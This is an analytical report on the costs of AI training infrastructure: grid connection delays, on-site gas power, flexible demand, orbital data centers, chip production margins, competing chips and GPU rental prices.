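A general fall in electricity prices would lower costs for every data center, but the new sources are too small to cause one by 2030. Fusion, restarted and new reactors, and Cape Station would together supply about 4 GW even if every project stays on schedule. Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centers could need 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue. Prices may well rise instead. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale electricity cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an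 independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some observers blame the grid operator's forecasts instead, and Ostrovsky points out that Texas, which also has many new data centers, saw a much smaller rise. Nationally, prices after inflation have been roughly flat since the early 2000s.

A developer can tolerate higher electricity prices more easily than a shortage of electricity. The modeled data center spends $1.12 on other things, mostly servers, for every kWh it uses. An owner who turned down geothermal power at 13 cents per kWh to wait for grid power at 8 cents would save 5 cents per kWh later, but while waiting would leave more than a dollar's worth of equipment idle for each kWh not delivered.

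## Getting power sooner: grid delays, on-site generation, flexible demand and data centers in orbit

### What a month without power costs

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training, but a developer needs hundreds of megawatts or more at one site by the date the chips arrive.

Epoch AI's one-gigawatt model allows a rough estimate of the cost of a delay. Of the $8.5 billion yearly bill, $0.9 billion is running costs, most of which stop when the computers do. The owner owes the other $7.6 billion whether or not the computers run, because it repays, with interest, the money spent on equipment and buildings. An idle month therefore costs about $0.63 billion, slightly more than the $0.59 billion for a full year of electricity.

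Delay also raises the cost of computing, because chips go out of date even when idle. If servers with a five-year useful life sit idle for the first six months, the owner has four and a half years to recover their cost, so the server cost per year of use rises by 11%. Servers are 60% of the total cost, so the total rises by nearly 7%, about as much as free electricity would save.

Developers therefore accept expensive power if it comes sooner. If the modeled site paid 5 cents more per kWh for three years while waiting for a grid connection, it would spend an extra $1.07 billion. It would lose the same amount by standing idle for about seven weeks.

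A delay costs the most when the site is finished and full of chips. A developer who learns of the delay early enough can postpone the chip order or send the chips elsewhere. Epoch AI's database of large data centers puts everything except the computing hardware at $14 billion per gigawatt, so a one-gigawatt site that is complete except for that hardware would cost about $150 million a month. The developer would still lose the revenue. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* uses public disclosures to put revenue at $9 million to $25 million per megawatt a year, or $0.75 billion to $2.1 billion a month for a gigawatt.

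### The wait for the grid

Power needs have grown much faster than utilities are used to. Training GPT-4 took about 30 MW, according to a 2024 analysis by IFP, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power required to train a frontier model has doubled every year since, and Ostrovsky writes that a single run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade. The largest American power plant can produce about 7 GW.

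A developer could use less power by training for longer, but IFP calculated that once a run exceeds about 14 months, the developer would have done better to start later with newer chips and software. Stretching GPT-4's 95-day run to 14 months would have cut its power needs by a factor of 4.4, equal to about two years of growth in training power at the current rate.

Building a data center takes 12 to 24 months, while connecting one to the grid takes three to seven years, according to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026). In late 2025 the utility AEP Ohio said it could not reliably serve any of the 13 GW of new data center demand in its territory until the end of 2031. For new power plants, the average time from joining the connection queue to selling electricity has risen from under two years in 2008 to about five.

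Some of the requests in the queue are speculative. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) reported in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* that AEP Ohio had requests for 35 GW in mid-2024, 68% of it for projects that didn't control their land. Developers file the same project with several utilities and build wherever they are approved first. Omaar and Pasricha (2026) argue in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* that such filings make the queue figures a poor measure of how much power data centers need. They are right about the figures, but a developer with land, money and a customer still has to wait behind the speculative requests.

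Equipment causes further delays. Gas turbines and the large transformers that connect power plants to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months historically, according to *US Grid Constraints* (2026) by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI infrastructure. In their account, a utility will typically promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

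Solar plants and batteries are quick to build, but they help less with grid connections than their capacity suggests. Before accepting a new customer, a grid operator checks how much its power plants can supply when demand is highest. That is increasingly in the evening, when solar output is falling. Each additional four-hour battery also does less to cover shortages longer than four hours. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect developers to add more than 20 GW each of solar plants and batteries a year, but expect the capacity operators can count on to grow by only about 15 GW a year from all sources. They estimate that the country's spare capacity will run out by 2027.

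### Gas plants beside the data center

Data centers most often avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning natural gas on site. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought its 140-megawatt Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, online in 122 days. The company rented 16-megawatt turbines that ordinary trucks can carry, along with 34 truck-mounted gas engines, rather than wait for new turbines. It has since moved the site's main supply to the grid. The industry calls this temporary use of on-site generation "bridge power."

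The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in the surrounding neighborhoods after xAI installed them. For its second Memphis data center, xAI put the power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that Mississippi let the turbines there run for up to 12 months as "temporary" units without an air permit, and that in March 2026 the state's permit board approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. Opponents are challenging the permit exemption in federal court.

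Pandey and colleagues listed the main kinds of equipment at the end of 2025:

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial gas turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Turbines based on jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | about 90 days (Rabobank) |

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity chemically, without burning it, so they emit far less nitrogen oxide and are easier to get permits for.

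A developer has to buy much more generating capacity than its computers use. One campus in Shackelford County, Texas, built for OpenAI, has 1.4 GW of computing equipment and 2.3 GW of gas engines. The extra capacity powers cooling on the hottest days and makes up for engines that are broken or being serviced. Holbrook and colleagues estimate the full cost of the power plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment.

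That figure allows a rough check on the electricity price. At the rate Epoch AI uses for data center buildings, $5 billion costs $650 million a year, or about 9 cents per kWh. An efficient engine burns about 8,500 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kWh, which adds 3.6 cents at $4.25 per million Btu. The total is just under 13 cents before maintenance, in the middle of Rabobank's range of 10 to 16.5 cents. Rabobank puts grid power for data centers at 9 to 9.5 cents. At the largest difference, 7.5 cents per kWh, on-site power would cost the modeled site an extra $530 million a year, which is less than the site would lose in one idle month.

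Training with on-site gas costs up to about 6% more than training with grid power that is available today, but less than training with grid power that arrives months late. The owner also takes on the capital, operating and reliability risks of a power plant (S&P Global, 2026).

Manufacturers have far more orders than they can fill quickly. GE Vernova, the largest American turbine maker, ended 2025 with 83 GW of orders. By September 2026, according to Holbrook and colleagues, a buyer of a new turbine had to wait until after 2030. Some buyers were taking over other companies' delivery slots instead, in one case at a total cost 46% above the original price. Engine makers are expanding faster than turbine makers. INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines used in Shackelford County, plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW a year by 2030.

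Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site equipment at AI data centers, but expect such plants to power only about 3 GW of computing equipment by the end of 2026. Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico intended for OpenAI, shows how the rest can be delayed. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year faces a long federal review, and a well-controlled gas plant reaches that level of nitrogen oxides at roughly 260 megawatts. The developer applied for two plants and promised to limit each one's emissions to just below 250 tons. After state officials objected and the public submitted 7,155 comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells. In August the state's supreme court paused the new permit proceeding.

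Jupiter's gas pipeline is also late. It was due in August 2026, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027. If all 1.3 GW of computing equipment had been installed and idle, the eight-month delay would have cost about $6.6 billion, more than the power plant.

### Batteries and flexible demand

Training strains a small power plant. Thousands of chips compute at the same moment and then all pause to exchange data, so the site's power draw rises and falls sharply. At xAI's Colossus, the swings reached 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, so xAI added 150 megawatts of batteries to absorb them. A large grid has enough spinning machinery to smooth out much of this, although SemiAnalysis has warned that gigawatt-scale training sites could destabilize even a grid.

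Batteries can also help a data center get a grid connection sooner. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of their capacity is spare the rest of the time. In 2025 Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated that American grids could take on 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if the new customers cut their use by 0.25% over the year, equivalent to 22 hours at full power. That is three quarters of the 100 GW that American AI data centers could need by 2030.

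The cost to a developer would be small. Leaving the modeled data center idle for 0.25% of the year wastes about $19 million in capital charges. Connecting to the grid one month sooner would offset 33 years of such interruptions.

Pausing a training run on purpose loses almost nothing except time, because developers already save its progress regularly in case chips fail. When a reader of Hyperdimensional, policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter, objected that nobody wants to interrupt a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the reply was that pauses of two to four hours, perhaps three to five times a month, would be enough, and that a battery could cover them. If the pauses came every month, they would add up to between 0.8% and 2.7% of the year, several times the Duke figure. Even at the top of that range, they would cost about $210 million a year, a third of what an idle month would cost.

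Whether batteries would be cheaper depends on how often the pauses happen. Running the modeled site for four hours takes about 3.2 GWh of storage, which at an assumed $200 per kWh would cost $650 million, or roughly $85 million a year. That is well under $210 million, but if the pauses total only 22 hours a year, letting the chips stop would be much cheaper, unless the batteries also do another job, such as smoothing the swings.

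The 76 GW is a national total, and the Duke researchers did not model whether transmission lines could deliver that power to any particular place. A training site needs a gigawatt or more in one location. The grid operator must also be able to trust that the cuts will happen, and Texas has gone furthest toward ensuring this. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, a data center there can connect at full size before the transmission lines are ready if the grid operator may cut its power use when the lines are overloaded. A site with its own power plant can instead accept a cap on what it takes from the grid, for example 100 megawatts for a 1,000-megawatt campus. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think flexibility could free up tens of gigawatts, but they doubt contracts and regulations will change fast enough for it to matter much in the next few years.

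### Splitting a run across sites

If no single site has enough power, a developer can train one model across several. The usual method gives each site a complete copy of the model and a different share of the training data. After each step, the sites combine the adjustments they calculated, so all the copies stay identical.

Distance matters less here than the capacity of the cables. A signal in optical fiber covers 2,000 kilometers in about 10 milliseconds, but the adjustments to a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 16 terabits. Sending them once over a connection that carries 10 terabits per second would take 1.6 seconds, which is tolerable if a training step takes 30 seconds but would slow training severely if a step takes two. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because a distant site can generate attempts for some time before it needs an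 updated copy of the model.

Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023. In October 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI outlined how a developer could do a 10 GW run at a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers, although they expected companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains why a single site could be enough. It forecasts that the largest run in late 2027 will use 2.5 million H100-equivalent chips, about half the planned capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site. One large site is also simpler, since the developer needs approval only once and fewer connections can fail. Splitting a run makes sense when several regions each have a few hundred megawatts to spare. It can save months, but it doesn't make the chips or the electricity cheaper.

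### Whether power or chips are the tighter limit

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity limits American computing capacity more than anything else. Some chip buyers agree, including Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the investor podcast BG2 in late 2025 that his main problem was power rather than chips. He worried that chips would sit in storage for lack of finished buildings with electricity and cooling, so construction was part of the problem.

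Epoch AI's researchers disagree. In December 2025 Anson Ho and colleagues argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and Ostrovsky makes the same case. They reason that energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. Buyers will pay several times the normal price for a cheap input if a shortage of it delays their use of an expensive one, and high prices bring in new suppliers. Holbrook and colleagues now count 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier.

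Prices support Epoch AI's side. The owner of a finished site with no electricity would gain by paying up to about $1.07 per kWh, which is the capital charge divided by the site's yearly electricity use. If power were truly unavailable, buyers would bid its price up toward that level, but they are paying 10 to 16.5 cents per kWh.

Money can shorten some delays, but it can't make a court rule sooner or get a transmission line through a dozen counties. Forecasts of on-site supply also differ widely. Rabobank cites S&P Global's expectation of 22 to 32 GW by 2030, about a quarter of new data center capacity, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. Even the lower forecast would be enough for two or three 10 GW training runs. Power shortages are therefore likely to delay particular sites by months or years and add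 a few percent to their costs, but unlikely to stop frontier training in the country as a whole. Chips are also scarce, so a company that gets power early may not have the chips to use it.

### Data centers in orbit

Some companies propose to avoid the grid by putting the computers in space. A satellite orbiting above the line between day and night can keep its solar panels in sunlight almost all the time. It needs no batteries for the night, no gas pipeline and no consent from local residents. Sunlight is also more than a third stronger above the atmosphere than at noon on the ground. Google's researchers estimate that a panel in such an orbit produces up to eight times as much electricity over a year as one on Earth.

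Their paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), describes a project called Suncatcher. In the example they modeled, 81 satellites fly within a kilometer of a central point, 100 to 200 meters from their neighbors, and exchange data by laser. They have to be that close because a training run needs extremely fast connections, and a laser beam spreads out with distance. In a laboratory test, one pair of transceivers carried 1.6 terabits per second in total. If each satellite had 28 kilowatts, like a current Starlink communications satellite, the 81 satellites would have 2.3 megawatts in total, about a sixtieth of Colossus's power when it opened.

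SpaceX has the largest plans. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data center satellites, and in February it bought xAI. Musk, who runs both companies, predicted at the time that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. He described launching a million metric tons of satellites a year, with each ton supplying 100 kilowatts of computing. At 100 tons per flight, SpaceX's Starship rocket would have to fly 10,000 times a year, about thirty times the number of orbital launches worldwide in 2025.

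Tests of data centers in orbit have been tiny so far. Starcloud, an American startup, launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with the imaging company Planet by early 2027. The H100 test is good evidence that ordinary chips can survive in orbit for a while, but it provides little evidence about what computing there would cost.

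Radiation seems manageable. Google's researchers tested one of the company's TPUs in a proton beam and found that its memory was the most sensitive part. Errors became irregular after a dose nearly three times what they expect a shielded chip to receive in five years, and no chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose, even at much higher doses. Occasional flipped bits would still corrupt calculations, so a long training run would need ways to catch these errors.

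Cooling is difficult in orbit because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. A radiator panel at 60°C emits about 1.25 kilowatts per square meter from its two sides combined, before counting the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. A gigawatt would need at least 0.8 square kilometers of these radiators, in addition to about 3 square kilometers of solar panels. Cooling in a vacuum is possible, despite what some critics say, but the radiators are heavy. At 5 kilograms per square meter, which is optimistic for current designs, they would take up 4 of the 10 kilograms per kilowatt that Musk allows for the whole satellite.

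### The launch price at which orbit would match the ground

The cost of power and cooling in orbit follows a simple formula:

cost per kW = launch price per kg × kg per kW + satellite hardware per kW

Google's researchers put the current launch price at $3,600 per kilogram and modeled their estimate on a Starlink satellite, which weighs about 20 kilograms per kilowatt. At those figures, launching a gigawatt would cost about $74 billion, nearly twice Epoch AI's price for an entire data center on the ground. The researchers expect the launch price to fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s if it drops by a fifth each time the total mass launched doubles. They think this would take about 180 Starship flights a year. Launching would then cost about $810 per kilowatt per year over a satellite's five-year life. They compare this with the $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt that American data centers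 spend on electricity each year, but the $810 excludes the cost of the satellite.

A fuller comparison starts with everything that orbit could replace. Servers and networking are necessary in either place, so the most that a developer could avoid is the building, its cooling and power equipment, and the running costs. In Epoch AI's figures these come to about $2.7 billion a year per gigawatt, a third of the total bill. Spread over five years at the rate Epoch AI uses for servers, $2.7 billion a year would pay for about $11,000 of satellite and launch per kilowatt. Orbit matches the ground at these launch prices:

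| Satellite hardware per kW | At 10 kg per kW | At 20 kg per kW |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $900 per kg | $450 per kg |
| $5,000 | $600 per kg | $300 per kg |
| $8,000 | $300 per kg | $150 per kg |
| $11,000 or more | never | never |

A current Starlink satellite costs around $1 million by outside estimates, or about $35,000 per kilowatt. Part of that pays for antennas that a data center wouldn't need, but the price would still have to fall by more than two thirds for orbit to be competitive, even if launches were free.

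Data centers in orbit would also be harder to repair, which makes them even less competitive. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs and their memory in 54 days, equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. On the ground, technicians can reset or replace faulty chips. If every such fault were permanent in orbit, an average of 80% of the chips would be working over five years, and the owner would need a quarter more servers for the same output. That would cost $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt and cut the $11,000 allowance to about $6,000. With hardware at $5,000 and 10 kilograms per kilowatt, the break-even launch price would then fall from $600 to $100 per kilogram.

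Sam Altman of OpenAI, a rival of Musk, called the idea "ridiculous" for now in February 2026, citing launch costs and the difficulty of fixing a broken GPU in space. Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space manufacturing company Varda, published a calculator in which an orbital gigawatt costs nearly three times as much as one on the ground. Supporters can reply that both judgments are based on something close to today's satellites, and that SpaceX has cut launch costs dramatically before. SpaceX would have to do so again, and make satellites far cheaper, before orbit could lower the cost of training. Google forecasts that launches will become cheap enough in the mid-2030s, while a data center that joined the slowest American grid queue today would be connected by the end of 2033.

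## What AI chips cost to make and what buyers pay for them

### From production cost to selling price

AI chips are the most expensive part of a server, and servers are the largest item in a data center's yearly cost. By late 2025 Nvidia had supplied about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia designs its chips, pays TSMC in Taiwan to make and assemble them, buys the memory from other companies, and sells the finished chips for several times what they cost to make.

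Nvidia's B200, part of the Blackwell generation introduced in 2024, costs about $6,400 to produce, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. It reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, Nvidia has $28,600 left after production costs, a gross margin of 82%, from which it must still pay for chip design and other expenses.

Nvidia doesn't publish its production costs, so Epoch AI gave each uncertain input a range and calculated the total for many random combinations. It assumed that 40% to 70% of the processor pieces work when made, and that 65% to 95% of the assembled packages pass their tests. A failed package wastes all the memory in it, which adds between $420 and $1,700 to the cost of each good chip. These uncertainties are small compared with the selling price, and the margin would still be 77% if the true cost were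 $8,000. 3DTested reported that an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James estimated a similar cost, about $6,000 for a B200 and $3,100 for the older H100.

Nvidia's overall margin is somewhat lower because it sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, whose other components probably carry a smaller markup. In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion, compared with 73.4% a year earlier. Operating expenses, which include chip design, were $9.2 billion, leaving an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, once said Nvidia had spent more than $10 billion on its modern chip designs. The company now makes that much operating profit in less than two weeks.

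Competition with Nvidia could therefore lower its prices by no more than its operating profit. Competition among Nvidia's suppliers could lower them a little further, since the $6,400 includes the profits of TSMC and the memory makers.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the current quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A fall to the midpoint, 71.5%, would imply a 12% price cut if production costs stayed the same, or a 13% rise in costs if prices did. Rising costs are the likelier explanation because memory is in short supply, and they would save buyers nothing.

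### If Nvidia earned half as much per chip

Suppose competition cut Nvidia's gross profit on a B200 by half, from $28,600 to $14,300. The chip would then sell for $20,700.

The effect on a data center's costs depends on how much of a server's price the chip accounts for. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center, servers cost $5.1 billion a year. The model sets that yearly cost at 24% of the purchase price, so the servers cost about $21 billion to buy. A rack of 72 chips draws roughly 132 kilowatts, so a gigawatt supports about 545,000 chips, and the servers cost $39,000 per chip. Taking $14,300 off that makes the servers 37% cheaper. Servers are 60% of the data center's yearly cost, so the total falls by 22%, or $1.9 billion.

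If the whole server price were revenue earned at Nvidia's company-wide margin of 74.8%, halving the profit would also cut the price by 37%. In the older cost split by Cottier and colleagues, chips made up 60% of the cost of a server, so the yearly bill would fall by only 15%. The larger saving probably fits current systems better, because Nvidia now supplies most of the rack.

Either way, the saving is two to three times what free electricity would bring. A run that cost as much as Grok 4 would be $70 million to $110 million cheaper if the owner of the chips passed the saving on. If Nvidia gave up its entire operating profit, the yearly bill would fall by about 40%.

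### Google's TPU

A developer can avoid Nvidia's margin by using another company's chips or designing its own. Google has used its own TPUs since 2015. Broadcom, an American chip company, helps turn Google's designs into chips that TSMC can manufacture, and charges Google for the finished chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore counts the price Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom as the cost of a TPU.

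Google's seventh-generation TPU, the TPUv7, can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an Nvidia H100, and Nvidia's GB200 version of Blackwell can do about 2.5 times as many. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that an hour on a TPUv7 cost Google 44% less than an hour on a GB200 would, and that an outside customer would pay about 30% less. Adjusted for the TPU's slightly lower speed, these estimated savings are 39% per operation for Google and 24% for the customer. Google keeps the difference between its cost and the customer's price as profit.

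Those savings are calculated at peak speed. A customer whose utilization on TPUs was a quarter lower than on Nvidia chips, say 26% instead of 35%, would save nothing. Utilization depends heavily on software. Nvidia has developed its programming platform, CUDA, since 2007, and most AI researchers learned to program on it. Google has years of experience with its own tools, but a new customer has to rewrite and retune the parts of its code that run closest to the chip.

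Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Anthropic trains Claude on TPUs, Amazon's chips and Nvidia's, and in October 2025 it announced a deal worth tens of billions of dollars for up to a million TPUs. Anthropic's use of TPUs is good evidence that they work for frontier training outside Google, but weaker evidence that they are cheaper, since a developer that can't get enough chips will buy whatever is available.

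### Amazon and AMD

Amazon offers its Trainium chips only through its own cloud service. When it launched servers with Trainium2 in December 2024, it advertised 30–40% better price-performance than its servers with Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more memory. At that ratio, the same work would cost 23–29% less. Amazon made the comparison using prices it sets, so it is weak evidence of what either chip costs Amazon.

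Anthropic is again the main outside user of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon opened a cluster for it in October 2025 with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, each about two thirds as fast as an H100. Live in the Future's *Semiconductors* argues that only Google has broken Nvidia's hold on training. That seems to understate Amazon's success, although this success depends on one customer in which Amazon has invested billions of dollars. Anthropic's engineers also work closely with Amazon's chip designers, and few other customers would get that much help.

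Like Nvidia, AMD sells GPUs to anyone, and its company-wide gross margin is a little above 50%. Its MI300X is rated at a peak of 1,307 trillion operations per second in the number format most common in training, compared with 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100. When SemiAnalysis tested both in December 2024, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion on the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work in training, and the H100 reached about 720 trillion. SemiAnalysis also found that bugs in AMD's software made training difficult without help from AMD's engineers.

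At those speeds, an MI300X is worth renting only if it costs at least 14% less per hour than an H100. In mid-2026 the cheapest on-demand MI300X cost $2.59 an hour, according to IntuitionLabs. That is 5% below the $2.74 that customers actually paid for H100s in October and 27% below the median advertised price of $3.53. The MI300X was therefore better value for a customer paying list prices, but not for one who could negotiate. AMD's software has improved since the test, which would favor the MI300X.

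Published examples of models trained entirely on AMD chips, such as ZAYA1 from the startup Zyphra, are small. OpenAI made a much larger commitment in October 2025, when it agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD chips over several years. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to about a tenth of AMD at one cent a share if the two companies meet certain targets. This works as a discount that doesn't appear in the price of the chips.

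### Chips that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta design

Most of the newer in-house chips are for inference, which is simpler than training because fewer chips have to work together. In January 2026, Microsoft announced the Maia 200, an inference chip that it said had 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was then using. Meta developed its MTIA chips mainly to rank posts and advertisements and began testing one for training in 2025. OpenAI is working with Broadcom on 10 gigawatts of its own chips. A headline in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports talks to install these chips, called Jalapeño, in a data center owned by SB Energy.

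Inference chips can still make training cheaper, because a model generates attempts during reinforcement learning in the same way it generates answers for customers. Microsoft plans to use Maia 200 to generate these attempts and to produce synthetic data. A developer could do the pre-training on Nvidia chips and much of the later work on its own chips. None of the three companies has published a cost per unit of training work.

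For companies this large, the cost of designing an inference chip is a minor obstacle. Live in the Future assumes a design cost of $500 million and calculates that OpenAI would recover it in 24 days at its current spending on inference, and Meta in under three months. If, more cautiously, each in-house chip saves $14,300, half of Nvidia's gross profit on a B200, the designer would recover $500 million after 35,000 chips, about 6% of what a one-gigawatt site holds. If a training chip with its network and software cost the $10 billion that Huang mentioned, the designer would need 700,000 chips, or about 1.3 gigawatts, to recover it. A chip that arrives two years late may never recover its cost, because it would be competing with a newer Nvidia generation.

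The design partner also adds a margin. Broadcom's chip business as a whole has a gross margin of roughly two thirds, and its custom AI chips probably have a lower one. If a chip cost $6,400 to make and the partner took a 50% margin, the developer would pay $12,800, still far below $35,000. Software and delays are therefore better explanations than the partner's profit for why most developers still train on Nvidia chips.

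Limited supply also helps keep Nvidia's prices high. Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on the same TSMC factories as Nvidia, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia has 63–70% of TSMC's capacity for the packaging method these chips need. In its latest quarter, Nvidia raised the amount it has promised to spend with suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion. Until a rival with a cheaper chip can get more of them made, it can't take many of Nvidia's customers, and Nvidia has little reason to lower its prices. Even so, custom chips are gaining market share, and the research firm TrendForce expects them to power nearly 28% of the AI servers shipped in 2026.

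### Rental prices from 2023 to late 2026

Many developers rent at least some of their chips, and rents have moved quite differently from production costs. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. The index combines advertised prices with a survey of contracts and gives the most weight to the largest cloud companies. The contract column shows the range that covers the middle half of prices for one-year rentals.

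| Period | Index, per chip-hour | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| July 2025 | $2.79 | $1.70–2.00 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

In 2023 TSMC couldn't package enough chips, and customers bid up the price of the few available. Over the next two years supply grew, dozens of new cloud companies entered the market, and Nvidia released faster chips that made the H100 less attractive. Amazon cut its H100 prices by about 44% in June 2025, which probably explains most of the index's drop that summer. The midpoint price of one-year contracts fell from just under $3 in late 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025.

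Contract prices then rose again, reaching a midpoint of $2.35 an hour in March 2026, 38% above the October low. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 80 million H100-hours, would have cost $136 million at the October price and $188 million on the same chips at the March price.

The cause was demand. Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that the cloud companies had sold out and that its older chips were also in full use, according to a transcript from VectorShift. By February 2026, SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out. The index barely moved during these months, probably because advertised prices mean little when no chips are available to rent. Contract prices are the better guide for a developer planning a training run.

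Later in the year, rental prices moved less uniformly. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an H100 price of $2.74 an hour from an index of actual transactions and $3.53 from 36 advertised prices. The price of the newer B200 rose much more. SemiAnalysis had it at $3.68 an hour in April and $6.62 in early December. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that the data company Ornn put the December price at $8.92, up from $6.38 three months earlier.

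Some recent reports, however, describe spare capacity and falling rents. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden surplus in November, and brokers told the publication that some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed. According to *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026), SpaceX cut the rent it charges for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 after Anthropic handed some back. New American restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies also freed some capacity. The head of one cloud company told TechCrunch that perhaps 1 gigawatt would return to the market, which he thought was too little to cause a glut. Ornn saw only a small, one-time dip.

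These accounts are compatible if the surplus is recent and mostly in large blocks of servers, while the indexes track smaller rentals. Even SpaceX's reduced price is above the Ornn figure, so it is too early to call this a return to the falling prices of 2024.

Rents this high could fall a long way. The data center Epoch AI modeled costs $8.5 billion a year for about 545,000 chips, or $1.78 per chip-hour if every chip is always in use. A customer paying $6.62 per chip-hour pays 3.7 times that. Developers that own their chips or signed long contracts before the shortage avoid most of the markup. Other developers would save more if the shortage ended than if Nvidia cut its margin by any plausible amount.

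Developers may also be unable to keep paying such rents. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that while GPU rents rose during 2026, the prices developers charged customers fell, partly because of a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers used much more AI, but their spending on it slowed sharply. If that continues, developers will have to rely more on investors to pay for chips, and rents could drop quickly when investors become cautious.

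### How long the chips stay useful

The modeled data center's yearly cost of $8.5 billion assumes that the servers last five years. A three-year life would raise it to $13 billion, or $2.72 per chip-hour, and a seven-year life would lower it to $7 billion, or $1.47 per chip-hour.

Cutting the equipment's life from five years to three raises the yearly bill more than any realistic electricity price would. Electricity would have to cost about 72 cents per kWh, nearly nine times the price in the model, to have the same effect. Extending the equipment's life to seven years saves $1.5 billion a year, two and a half times as much as free electricity would.

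Companies disagree about how many years of use to assume. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. These accounting choices change reported profits but not how long a chip is worth running.

Chips stay useful for the largest training runs for less than seven years. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically came out 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years for individual designs. A developer that buys a chip a year after its release can expect about three years of frontier training from it. The H100, which began shipping in late 2022, reached the typical 3.9 years in the autumn of 2026.

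An A100 from 2020 does about a third as much computation per watt as a newer B200. Mixing old and new chips in one training run doesn't help much, because the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones after every step.

Old chips are still useful for most of the other work that goes into a model. Final runs took only 10–23% of R&D compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. Experiments, synthetic data generation and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning can run on smaller groups of older chips, as can inference. Nvidia said in November 2025 that even its Ampere chips, introduced in 2020, were in full use. The company has an interest in saying so, but the H100's rental price rose in its fourth year, which supports the claim.

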